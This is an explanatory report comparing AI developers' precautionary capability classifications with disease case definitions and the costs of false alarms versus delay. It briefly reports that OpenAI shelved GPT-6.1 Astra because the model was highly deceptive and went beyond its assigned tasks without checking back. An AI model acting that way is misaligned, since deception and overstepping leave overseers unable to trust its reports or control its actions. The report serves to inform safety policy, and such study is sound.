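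Testing a model's autonomy, meaning its ability to carry out long projects or AI research without supervision, requires long tasks and skilled people for comparison. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran a controlled study in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 real tasks. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when allowed to use it. The study took several months, and it would be a mistake to apply its result to the models of late 2026. METR has since found the study hard to repeat because many programmers no longer want to work without AI.

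Expert review from inside the company may be quicker. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on its premises. This gives the evaluators access they would not otherwise have, though they still depend on OpenAI's cooperation.

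### Acting as if the threshold had been crossed

Confirmation that a model has a dangerous capability may come too late to be useful, so developers sometimes treat a model as if it had crossed a capability threshold when they cannot rule out that it has. Under this practice, called precautionary classification, a developer applies stronger safeguards unless it has evidence that the model is safe, rather than waiting for evidence of danger.

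In May 2025, Anthropic acted on an unconfirmed sign of dangerous capability in Claude Opus 4. The threshold was whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a small trial, people using the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people using only the internet. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but for the first time it could not clearly rule this out. It tightened the protection of the model's weights and added filters that block dangerous requests about such weapons.

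OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its users. The company treated it as "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below Critical, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had already set out plans for stronger safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High level. The classification triggered further training to refuse dangerous requests, constant automated monitoring and penalties for accounts that misused the system.

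Later evidence has not settled whether either decision was correct. The 2025 laboratory trial found that the models of that period gave novices no clear benefit. This counts somewhat against the classifications, but the result was too uncertain to show that the classifications were wrong. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating in August 2025, again without definitive evidence, and by then the precautionary rating was starting to look normal.

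Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each "critical capability level", so that a warning should come before a model is dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking in 2025. Google judged that the model was still below the critical level but that a version released in the following months might reach it, so it tested more often and sped up work on safeguards. In November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had also passed the alert threshold without reaching the critical level. The warning had therefore come at least one model generation before the critical level, as intended.

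OpenAI's decision on Astra in August 2026 is the clearest case in which later evidence supported the precaution. OpenAI had only a few days of internal test results and some expert assessments when it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it told the public the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its uses as an agent, including in training. It also delayed parts of the model's development and release. (A two-week pause in some training that summer had a different cause, the Hugging Face incident.)

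OpenAI's own tests confirmed the Critical rating in September, and the AI Security Institute's results supported it in December. Irregular also found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, rose from 27% to 59%. But neither model solved any of the FrontierCyber challenges rated Elite.

In late September 2026, OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The concern was the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, so this was not strictly a precautionary classification. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*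 (Kanchwala) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original *Wall Street Journal* report did not identify.

OpenAI cancelled the release, a much stronger step than adding safeguards. Less than a month earlier, it had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model to date, so a good result for one version evidently didn't guarantee one for the next. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether the two evaluations were right about GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model never reached the users and independent testers who might have found out.

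## How do health and veterinary authorities tell suspected from confirmed cases?

AI developers have no agreed tests for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. For many diseases, health and veterinary authorities have written case definitions that set out in advance what counts as a case. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes one for new strains of influenza. According to CDC's *Novel Influenza A Virus Infections*, such criteria let officials in different places classify and count cases in the same way. Doctors are not supposed to use them to diagnose patients or choose treatment.

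### Signs, exposure and laboratory results

Most case definitions combine three kinds of evidence. Signs of illness usually appear first, but many diseases share them. Exposure, such as contact with an infected animal, makes one explanation more likely than the others. Laboratory results are the most specific evidence and often the slowest to arrive.

How a definition combines its criteria matters as much as the criteria themselves. Suppose vets check farms for blisters on the animals and for recent contact with an infected herd. Each criterion is met on 80% of infected farms and 10% of healthy ones, and the two occur independently within each group. A definition that requires at least one criterion covers 96% of infected farms and 19% of healthy ones, while one that requires both covers 64% and 1% respectively. If 10 farms in 1,000 are infected, about 198 farms meet the looser definition,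 10 of them infected, and about 16 meet the stricter one, 6 of them infected.

Most case definitions have tiers so that authorities can use a loose definition to decide whom to test and isolate, and a strict one to decide which cases to count or which herds to kill.

### Novel influenza A

A novel influenza A virus is one to which people have little or no immunity, usually because it has been circulating in birds or pigs. Under CDC's current case definition, in effect since 29 September 2024, a patient meets the clinical criteria with just one symptom from a first list (cough, sore throat, fever, breathing difficulty or red eyes) or two from a second list of less specific symptoms, such as headache, fatigue and vomiting. Either way, there must be no more likely explanation for the symptoms.

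Four kinds of exposure count:

- close contact with a confirmed human case;
- a shared exposure with a confirmed case, such as a visit to the same live animal market;
- contact with animals that have confirmed influenza A, or with their surroundings or raw products; and
- exposure to the virus in a laboratory after a lapse in protective equipment.

The tiers combine these with laboratory results.

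| Tier | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Suspect | Symptoms, exposure and a positive test for influenza A, with no laboratory result that rules out a novel strain |
| Probable | A positive confirmatory molecular test or a matching genetic sequence, even without symptoms; *or* symptoms and a presumptive positive on a test designed for novel strains such as H5 or H7; *or* symptoms, exposure and results that point to a variant strain such as H1v or H3v |
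| Confirmed | Symptoms and a positive confirmatory molecular test or matching sequence; *or* live virus grown from the patient's sample; *or* at least a fourfold rise in antibodies between two blood samples, with no other explanation such as vaccination |

A poultry worker whose eyes turn red a few days after she handles infected birds has a listed symptom and a listed exposure. She is not yet a suspect case, because she has not tested positive for influenza A, but CDC allows health departments to put people like her in an extra category, "persons under investigation". If a general test finds influenza A of an unknown strain, she becomes a suspect case. A presumptive positive on an H5 test makes her a probable case, and a positive confirmatory test makes her a confirmed one. If the laboratory finds an ordinary seasonal strain instead, she no longer meets the case definition.

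Her colleague also has a positive confirmatory test but feels well, so he is only a probable case, although the laboratory evidence is the same as hers. One plausible reason is that a swab can pick up virus that a worker has breathed in without becoming infected. If his antibodies later rise fourfold, he becomes a confirmed case even though he has never been ill.

The suspect tier is stricter than its name implies because it excludes patients who caught the virus from an unrecognised source, however ill they are. They would meet the case definition only after a more specific test. This could be a serious gap at the start of a pandemic, when the virus has begun to spread between people who have never been near a farm.

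Most of the protective response begins when a case is suspected. In Oregon, local health officials must report suspect cases to the state immediately and investigate them. Oregon Health Authority's *Novel Influenza A* also tells them to help suspect cases get tested and get prompt access to oseltamivir, an antiviral drug, on the same terms as confirmed cases. The Washington State Department of Health calls for infection control while tests are pending, but for a search for the source and onward spread only once a case is confirmed. *Capacity of Public Health Surveillance*, a survey of 47 US jurisdictions, found that in 2009 more than 90% required reports of suspected and probable cases of new influenza subtypes, smallpox, SARS and wild polio.

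CDC wants probable cases to receive the same care and investigation as confirmed ones, so the distinction makes little difference to the patient and matters more for the statistics. CDC's published counts now include both confirmed and probable cases (Lin, 2024, *2024 Changes to the National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System*). Suspect cases can lead to a good deal of work without appearing in those counts.

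### Foot-and-mouth disease

Foot-and-mouth disease is a highly contagious viral disease of cattle, pigs, sheep and other cloven-hoofed animals. It is hard to identify from its signs because the blisters look the same as those of other blistering diseases, and sheep rarely develop any. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (USDA APHIS) is responsible for the case definition.

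USDA APHIS's *Case Definition Foot and Mouth Disease (FMD)* (2023) classifies a susceptible animal as a suspect case if it has signs that fit the disease, if information links it to the disease, or if a routine antibody screen gives any result other than negative. For influenza, CDC requires symptoms, exposure and a positive test together. The looser animal definition leads to far more false alarms, which makes sense for a virus that can spread through a herd before most of the animals look ill. Signs usually begin three to five days after infection but can take up to 14 days.

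A suspect animal becomes a presumptive positive case, equivalent to a probable case, when a laboratory other than the National Veterinary Services Laboratories gets a result other than negative. Only the national laboratories can confirm a case. Isolating and sequencing the virus is enough on its own. Otherwise, they need either sequencing and a positive PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material, or positive results on two different antibody tests, and the animal must also have signs of the disease or a link to it.

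The choice of test affects how long a farmer waits for a result. USDA APHIS's *Foot-and-Mouth Disease (FMD) Response Ready Reference Guide* (2024) estimates four hours for PCR, three days for one of the antibody tests and about a week for isolating the virus. The most conclusive evidence may therefore arrive several days after the quickest.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/689* (2020) defines suspected and confirmed cases but has no probable tier. A case is suspected if there are signs of the disease, a test result indicates that the disease is likely, or a link with a confirmed case has been established. To confirm a case, a laboratory must isolate the virus or get a positive result from another test on animals that also have signs or a link to another case. These general definitions apply wherever the EU has not written a specific one for the disease.

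### How a suspicion closes a farm

The basic EU law is *Regulation (EU) 2016/429* (2016), known as the Animal Health Law. Its chapter *Disease control measures for listed diseases* requires authorities who suspect a "category A" disease to take preliminary measures while they are still investigating. Category A diseases are among the most serious. They do not normally occur in the EU, and authorities must begin to eradicate them as soon as they are found.

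The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/687* (2020) requires the farmer to act first, by isolating the suspected animals, protecting manure and other contaminated material, and stopping all movements of susceptible animals on or off the farm. The authority must then immediately place the farm under official surveillance and ban movements of other animals and of any products that could carry the disease. Official vets examine the animals and take samples. Meanwhile, the authority checks records of the animals and vehicles that entered or left the farm during a set period before the suspicion, so that it knows where else to look for the disease if the result is positive.

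Farmers may not kill susceptible animals during this time without permission, even as a precaution, because doing so could spread the virus and destroy evidence of how far the infection had got.

Restrictions on neighbouring farms are optional at this stage. In deciding whether to set up a temporary restricted zone, the authority considers how many animals are nearby, how the disease spreads, how little it knows about where the infection came from, and any delay in confirming the disease. A longer wait for laboratory results is therefore a reason to restrict more farms, even though the evidence that the first farm is infected has not grown stronger.

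American officials have more discretion. USDA APHIS's *Policy for the Investigation of Potential Foreign Animal Disease/Emerging Disease Incidents (FAD/EDI)* (2024) rates suspicion of a foreign disease as high if the findings fit that disease and generally do not fit a domestic one, intermediate if they fit both, and low if they generally fit only the domestic one. According to USDA APHIS's *VS Guidance 12001.5 Ready Reference Guide*, a specially trained vet contacts the owner within 8 hours and visits within 24. The vet then recommends whether to impose a quarantine or a hold order, which state officials can do before any laboratory result comes back.

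Laboratories usually work faster when suspicion is higher. They test high-suspicion samples on the day they arrive, with overtime if necessary. Intermediate-suspicion samples get a result within two business days of sampling, and low-suspicion samples join the ordinary queue. The exception, called Priority A, covers animals or products held up in interstate or international trade. Their samples get urgent treatment even when suspicion is low, because a quick negative result helps the people waiting to move them.

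The later tiers allow harsher measures.

| Tier | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | Compulsory movement ban on the farm; optional temporary zone around it | Visit by a specialist; quarantine where officials think it necessary |
| Presumptive positive | No such tier | Officials may kill animals on the first farm, must quarantine the relevant premises or areas, and discuss a wider halt to animal movements |
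| Confirmed | Compulsory killing of susceptible animals on the farm, protection and surveillance zones around it, and tracing of everything that might have carried the disease | Other approved laboratories may begin testing; sequencing helps officials choose a vaccine |

The American entries for a presumptive case come from USDA APHIS's *FMD Response Plan* (2020), a draft prepared for response exercises. The plan would let officials start killing animals on the first farm before the national laboratories confirm the disease. This is consistent with a USDA APHIS glossary, which counts a farm with a presumptive case as "infected premises". Waiting for full confirmation could make the outbreak worse, since infected animals produce more virus every day they are alive.

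The EU also allows exceptions to its rule that killing starts at confirmation. Authorities may order preventive killing on a suspected farm when the wider disease situation requires it. After confirmation, they may postpone killing if they vaccinate the animals, and may spare rare breeds if they can show that this is safe. Suspicion is enough to justify a movement ban because the ban, though it costs the farmer money, can end the next day. Killing a herd is irreversible, so authorities normally need better evidence first.

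### When a case is ruled out

In the EU, a farm with a suspected case of disease stays closed until the authority has ruled the disease out. The farmer does not have to prove anything, but the farm cannot reopen just because the disease is in doubt. Anthropic and OpenAI followed similar reasoning when they added safeguards to models in which they could not rule out dangerous capabilities. Unlike those companies, a veterinary authority has an agreed way of reaching a negative result. One article of EU law covers lifting the preliminary measures once that result arrives, and another requires authorities to review the measures as the investigation produces findings.

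In the United States, the investigation formally ends when officials confirm the disease or rule it out under the case definition, even if the animals are still sick. Laboratories are told to rule out foreign diseases before testing for domestic ones, so a farmer may learn that a herd doesn't have foot-and-mouth disease before finding out what is wrong with it. After a negative result, officials can ask for new samples if the circumstances still look suspicious, which is a useful safeguard for animals tested early in an infection.

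For novel influenza, a suspect case loses that status when laboratory evidence rules out a novel strain. CDC doesn't have to correct its published total, because the total never included suspect cases. But the patient has already had tests and perhaps a course of antivirals, and a farm where infection is ruled out has lost some days of trade.

### Changing the definition during an outbreak

Some definitions widen automatically once there is a confirmed case. Under the general EU definition, an animal with no signs and no test result becomes a suspected case if officials link it to a confirmed one. Under CDC's exposure criteria, contact with a patient similarly counts only after that patient's infection has been confirmed.

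Authorities can also relax the rules on who may test samples. In the first investigation of an American foot-and-mouth outbreak, only the national laboratory can confirm the disease. After that, approved state and university laboratories can run PCR tests on new samples. The national laboratory must still confirm any presumptive positive from outside the control area, the region where officials restrict movements. It also routinely receives samples from inside the area to monitor the disease.

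Location matters because a positive result is more likely to be correct where the base rate of infection is higher. If a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, only about 1% of its positive results will be correct in a country where one animal in 10,000 is infected, compared with about 96% in an area where one in five is infected.

Rewriting a definition takes longer. State epidemiologists approved the new influenza definition on 13 June 2024, and it took effect 108 days later. An earlier CDC version described the illness only as compatible with influenza, and the 2024 version replaced this with the lists of symptoms. A doctor might well have doubted that red eyes alone were compatible with influenza, so the new wording is probably looser on this point as well as more precise.

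A change like this can make an outbreak look larger or smaller even when the number of infections hasn't changed. Lin told health departments not to reclassify cases reported before 29 September 2024. They therefore didn't have to reopen old files, but counts from before and after that date are not strictly comparable.

Authorities can also change what a suspicion triggers without changing the definition of a suspected case. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/322* (2026) now lets officials allow some animals that cannot catch the suspected disease back onto a closed farm, if they were away when the suspicion arose. For example, a horse could return to a farm with suspected foot-and-mouth after a risk assessment and with precautions against spreading the virus. This reduces the disruption to the farmer even though the suspicion is just as strong.

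### Events with no known cause

All of these definitions start from a named disease, so they are little help with an outbreak of an unidentified one, such as the first cases of SARS. The International Health Regulations, the agreement on disease control that binds nearly every country, once covered only three diseases. The 2005 version requires countries to notify WHO of any event that may constitute "a public health emergency of international concern". *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* explains that this includes chemical and nuclear events and events with an unknown agent.

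Annex 2 of the Regulations contains a decision instrument for identifying such events. *Global Public Health Security* lists its four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

A country must notify WHO if it answers yes to at least two of the questions. It must also notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or human influenza caused by a new subtype, without going through the questions.

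Suppose several patients have severe pneumonia, all the usual tests are negative, and two of their nurses have died. The event is serious and unusual, so the country has to notify WHO, even though it has no diagnosis and may not know how the disease spreads. Officials need to be reasonably sure of the facts that make the event alarming, but they don't need to know its cause.

The disadvantage is that words such as "serious" and "significant" leave room for disagreement. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues measured this disagreement in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011). They sent ten short fictional scenarios to 193 national focal points, the offices that countries designate for contact with WHO, and 142 (74%) replied between November 2009 and January 2010. For each scenario, the officials gave a personal opinion, answered the four questions and then decided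 whether the Regulations required notice. Seven public health experts independently assessed the same scenarios, and the researchers used their answer as the standard when at least five agreed.

The experts judged that five events required notice and four did not. They could not agree about the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which 78% of the officials would have notified. On the other nine, the officials were much better at recognising events that required notice than at clearing those that did not:

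| | Five events requiring notice | Four events not requiring notice |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of officials who agreed with the experts | 82% | 51% |
| Events the median official judged correctly | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 |

The median official had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. An official's decision to notify therefore multiplied the odds that the experts would agree by only 1.6 (0.8 divided by 0.5). This is not a strong signal, though the estimate is rough because it rests on only nine scenarios.

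Officials mostly agreed when common sense was enough to decide. Few doubted that heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water was serious. They disagreed more about whether a moderate rise in dengue was serious, or whether a bacterial infection resistant to every antibiotic was unexpected when resistance was already rising. They had particular trouble with the question about international spread. In a scenario much like the pneumonia outbreak above, some officials may have considered how far a SARS-like virus could spread globally, and others whether it was about to cross a border.

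About 64% of officials also broke the two-out-of-four rule at least once, and this affected 15% of all assessments. Outside the polio scenario, where the rule does not apply, officials found at least two criteria satisfied in 71% of assessments but thought notice was required in only 66%. Following the rule strictly would have made them less accurate, because notifying every event they judged to meet at least two criteria would have lowered their median specificity from two in four to one in four, with no significant gain in sensitivity.

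The experts followed the rule every time and still cleared four events, evidently because they answered "yes" less often. This suggests that the main weakness is the wording of the four questions, and that enforcing the rule more strictly would help little. Haustein and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, more specific criteria and more worked examples. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) also concludes that more prescriptive criteria could improve results, along with training for the people who report.

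Officials probably did better in the survey than they would in practice, because the scenarios included all the necessary facts and no country's exports depended on the answers. Officials may also have thought an unnecessary notice would look better than a missed one, which would exaggerate their sensitivity. The expert standard is also open to some doubt, because three focal points supplied people for both the panel and the survey. WHO paid for the study and employed two of its authors, though the findings on specificity reflect poorly on WHO's instrument.

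A WHO audit from the same period found that focal points were not yet a major source of early information about real events. Haustein and colleagues suspect that the obstacles were weak surveillance, poor communication within governments, and political and economic pressure. Officials who notify WHO do seem to use Annex 2. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* found that 76% of those who had notified WHO of a potential emergency said they had based the decision mostly or completely on it.

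Haustein and colleagues do not consider the low specificity a major concern as long as countries send few notifications. In their survey, 69% of respondents had used Annex 2 less than once a month or not at all in the previous year, so WHO could investigate a fair number of events that turned out not to matter. An authority that received hundreds of reports a week would need a much more specific instrument or a much larger staff.

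## What do false alarms cost, and what does delay cost?

If a health authority acts on loose criteria, it will sometimes respond to a false alarm, but waiting for strict criteria will sometimes make it respond too late. After a false alarm, people can usually add up the money spent on the response and the injuries it caused. The harm from a delay is harder to estimate, because it depends on how the outbreak would have gone if the authority had acted sooner.

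### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976 CDC identified a new influenza virus in samples from army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. The virus, known as swine flu, resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Sencer and Millar recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that blood tests showed it had spread from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits. Investigators found no sign that the recruits had been near pigs, and found only that winter's ordinary influenza in the surrounding communities. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (Krause, 2006) describes the illness as mild apart from one or two deaths.

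The detection was correct. The virus was new, it could pass between people, and those under 50 had no antibodies to it. Officials did not know whether it would keep spreading, and they had an unusual reason to decide quickly. Manufacturers, who grew influenza vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the batch for the following winter and normally slaughtered the roosters at that point. Without roosters, they could not have resumed production for several months.

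On 13 March the health secretary received a memo with four options. The CDC's director recommended buying enough vaccine for the whole population, at an estimated cost of $137 million, reasoning that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford accepted the plan, and Congress approved the money.

In that reasoning, the cost of a false alarm is money, and the campaign cost little, at about $3 for each of the 45 million people vaccinated in ten weeks. But some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, which comes to roughly 450 cases. Sencer and Millar consider it unsettled whether the vaccine caused them, but acknowledge that most epidemiologists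 at the time thought there were more cases than normal.

The vaccine prevented no detectable swine flu, because the virus was never found outside Fort Dix. Laboratories in Washington, Boston, Virginia and Taiwan produced results suggesting that it had spread, but all of them were wrong. On 16 December, officials halted the campaign and stopped using influenza vaccines generally, so people at high risk had to wait until at least 7 February, 53 days later, for protection against the ordinary strain.

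On 7 February the new health secretary also dismissed Sencer, who was CDC's director, so Sencer's account is partly a defence of his own decision. He and Millar argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than underreact, and that an unnecessary campaign is a small loss compared with a pandemic.

This is a good argument for making the vaccine, which the manufacturers could not have done in time if they had waited, but a weaker one for injecting it. One member of CDC's advisory committee wanted to stockpile the vaccine instead. Officials feared that once the virus reappeared it would spread faster than they could vaccinate people, and the fact that it took ten weeks to reach 45 million suggests that this fear was reasonable. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Kilbourne (2006), the virologist who supplied the vaccine strain, still defends his opposition to stockpiling.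 By the time the injections began in the autumn, however, more than seven months had passed without a confirmed case outside the army base, and the government made little use of that evidence. Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate", and that a programme is harder to change or stop once a president has endorsed it.

The campaign also damaged public trust, for reasons that had little to do with the vaccine's safety. Manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover injury claims, which Sencer and Millar think the public took as a sign that something was wrong with it. The press also heavily covered the deaths of three elderly people who had visited the same clinic, although investigators found no evidence that the vaccine was responsible.

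### The plague scare in India

In September 1994, India's National Institute of Communicable Diseases confirmed the country's first outbreaks of human plague in 28 years. *Troops battle to contain India's outbreak of plague* (Nandan, 1994) reported bubonic plague in the state of Maharashtra and pneumonic plague, which attacks the lungs and can spread through the air, in the industrial city of Surat.

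An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 people fled Surat. More than 45,000 people cancelled trips to India, according to an essay published by Montana State University. Airports in Rome and Milan fumigated aircraft arriving from India, and Moscow imposed a six-day quarantine on passengers and banned travel to India.

The plague outbreak in India was much smaller than people had feared. World Resources Institute's *The Black Death Revisited* gives 56 deaths nationwide, and Los Angeles Times' *India Plague Epidemic Called ‘Limited Outbreak’* reported that a WHO-sponsored team called it a "limited outbreak". In the same article, the acting president of India's federation of exporters said that embargoes and cancelled orders would cost the country more than $1.2 billion in foreign sales. That forecast came from an interested party and may be too high, but it also left out lost tourist spending.

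The alarm was at least partly justified, because plague had killed people. David Dennis of the CDC, a member of the WHO team, credited the authorities with preventing something much worse, partly by handing out antibiotics widely. A successful response can make the original warning look exaggerated. The exporters' losses came from decisions by foreign governments and customers, which Indian health officials could not control once the news was out. Such losses also give a government a reason to conceal the next outbreak.

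### Foot-and-mouth disease in Britain

Britain suffered from both delay and false alarms in the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001. The timeline below comes from *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002), a review by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog. The last column gives later estimates of how many farms already had the virus, a number officials did not know at the time.

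| Date | What officials did | Confirmed cases | Farms with the virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February | Suspected the disease at an abattoir in Essex and banned livestock movements within 8 km | 0 | – |
| 20 February | Confirmed the disease and stopped certifying livestock for export | 1 | At least 57 |
| 21 February | Widened the local ban to 10 km | 2 | – |
| 23 February, 5 pm | Closed livestock markets and banned movements nationwide | 5 | About 119 |

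Confirmation took only a day. The harmful delay was the three days between confirmation and the national ban, when officials knew the disease was in the country but not how far it had spread. They thought local controls would be enough and an unprecedented national ban would be disproportionate. The known cases were almost all in pigs, which farmers move around the country much less than sheep. When the ban came, officials knew of about one in every 24 infected farms, but many in the livestock industry called it premature because there were only five confirmed cases.

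One early measure seems to have made things worse. Once dealers could no longer export their animals, they moved them around Britain to find other buyers. The disease reached seven more counties in those three days.

Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who advised the government, told MPs that a national ban three days earlier would have reduced the epidemic by a third to a half, according to The Independent's *Faster response could have cut farm virus in half*. The epidemic reached 2,026 farms, so by his estimate the earlier ban would have spared roughly 700 to 1,000 of them. The National Audit Office cautions that his estimate came from a model still in development and that the data later improved. Still, an effect of that size is plausible because the number of infected farms about doubled in those three days.

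The epidemic cost the public sector more than £3 billion and the private sector more than £5 billion. An earlier ban would not necessarily have saved a third to a half of this. Most of the private loss was in tourism, because closed footpaths and pictures of burning carcasses kept visitors away, and a smaller epidemic would have had some of those too. The Treasury also put the net loss to the economy at less than £2 billion, because people spent much of the money elsewhere. Payments to farmers and the direct cost of fighting the disease, together nearly £2.7 billion, probably depended more closely on the number of infected farms. A very rough estimate of what the three-day delay cost the taxpayer is a third to a half of that £2.7 billion, or £0.9 billion to £1.3 billion.

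An unnecessary ban would almost certainly have cost less. Officials first imposed the ban for seven days. The National Farmers' Union put farmers' uncompensated losses at £900 million for the 32-week epidemic, so one wasted week would presumably have cost a small fraction of that.

Long bans do much more damage. *Foot and Mouth Disease and Cryptosporidiosis* reports that by the end of the epidemic, officials had slaughtered about 4.2 million animals to control the disease and another 2 million on welfare grounds because farmers could not move them. *National Livestock Movement Bans May Prove Economically Damaging* (The Dairy Site, 2019) describes later modelling, led by Mike Tildesley of the University of Warwick, which suggests that a more local ban could stop the disease just as well with less economic harm. But officials can only target a local ban if they know where the virus is, and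 nobody knew that in February 2001. Starting with a national ban and narrowing it as officials trace the infection would avoid some of the harm. After the epidemic, the government told Parliament that it would in future impose a national ban as soon as it confirmed the first case (Hansard, 2002).

### Farms that tested negative

Three-quarters of farmers' reports of suspected disease during the epidemic were false alarms, but the agriculture department encouraged farmers to keep reporting. The national laboratory, which normally tested about 500 field samples a year for diseases of this kind, received 15,400 in just over seven months. It could confirm a positive sample in three or four hours but needed up to four days to be sure of a negative one, so a healthy farm could wait much longer for an answer than an infected one.

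Officials could not keep up, and they began to act on weaker evidence. Vets confirmed cases from the signs of disease without waiting for the laboratory. From late March, officials also had animals slaughtered on farms where a vet was suspicious but unsure, and on farms next to infected ones. The National Audit Office gives the results of the laboratory tests on these farms:

| Reason for slaughter | Share of farms with test results | Positive | Negative |
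|---|---|---|---|
| A vet diagnosed the disease from its signs | 90% | 78% | 22% |
| A vet suspected the disease but was unsure | 78% | 16% | 84% |
| The farm was next to an infected one | 5% | 30% | 70% |
| The farm had some other dangerous contact | 8% | 41% | 59% |

Later studies give similar figures for the farms that officials classed as infected. Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic*, report that 1,320 of 1,720 samples were positive, or 77%. Ferris, King and colleagues (2006) found no virus, antibodies or genetic material in samples from 390 of 1,730 farms, and suggested that officials may have overstated the size of the epidemic. But a negative result did not prove that a farm was healthy. Vets sampled only a few animals on each farm, some infections were too recent to detect, and some samples may have been damaged on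 the way to the laboratory.

The results for neighbouring farms are the least reliable because the laboratory tested very few of them, probably mostly those where animals looked ill. The true share with the disease was therefore likely well below 30%. This matters because there were many of these farms. *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* counts 8,570 premises where officials had animals killed as a precaution, more than four for every infected farm.

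Officials expected most of these farms to be free of the disease. Their modellers had estimated that a farm within 1.5 km of an infected one had a 17% chance of becoming infected later. At that rate, killing all the animals nearby would clear almost five farms that would have stayed healthy for each one that would have become infected. Supporters accepted this because the modellers thought culling on neighbouring farms, along with faster work on infected ones, might halve an epidemic that could otherwise reach 4,000 cases.

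Alex Donaldson of the Institute for Animal Health, one of the department's advisers, thought vets could have watched cattle instead, since cattle show clear signs of the disease and sheep often do not. The timing also raises doubts about the cull. New cases peaked on 30 March, three days after the 48-hour target for culling neighbouring farms took effect. Newly infected animals usually take at least three days to show signs, so the policy can hardly explain the peak, though it may have sped up the decline.

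The delay in February probably caused more of these false alarms. If officials had stopped animal movements sooner, they would have had fewer outbreaks to respond to in March and less reason to kill healthy animals.

### Do people stop responding to false alarms?

People who have heard several false alarms may also ignore the next warning. Researchers have studied this most directly with tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows.

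Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, holding other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. They found that earlier warnings prevented about as many deaths as false alarms caused. The National Weather Service therefore could not reduce casualties simply by issuing more warnings or fewer.

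Simmons and Sutter had records of deaths and injuries but not of whether people had taken shelter. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed people soon after severe storms about what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to protect themselves. In the researchers' model, a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking action.

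The same people had little idea how common false alarms were. Almost two-thirds rated their frequency 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of warnings were false alarms in most areas. If people do not notice false alarms, it is unclear why they would respond less. Some other difference in counties with many false alarms, such as weaker storms, may explain the result. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about it and note that earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes mostly found no such effect.

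*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) also found no such effect in a survey of about 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, though 44% also said they would be more critical of them.

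This study could easily have missed a real effect. The false alarm ratio averaged about 87% in the respondents' counties, and around 30% of respondents lived where every recent warning had been false, so the ratio varied little. People may also say they would respond better than they do. False alarms probably make some people less responsive, but the effect is uncertain in size and much weaker than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. Most people seem willing to tolerate a high rate of false alarms when sheltering takes a few minutes and the danger is obvious.

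### What a false alarm costs in AI

A false alarm about an AI model can delay its release. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm Astra's Critical rating for hacking. If the suspicion had been wrong, OpenAI's restrictions would have held back a model that was safer than suspected for about that long. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which left users waiting from October until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Outsiders cannot put a price on either delay because they cannot work out what the model would have earned or how many customers would have gone to competitors.

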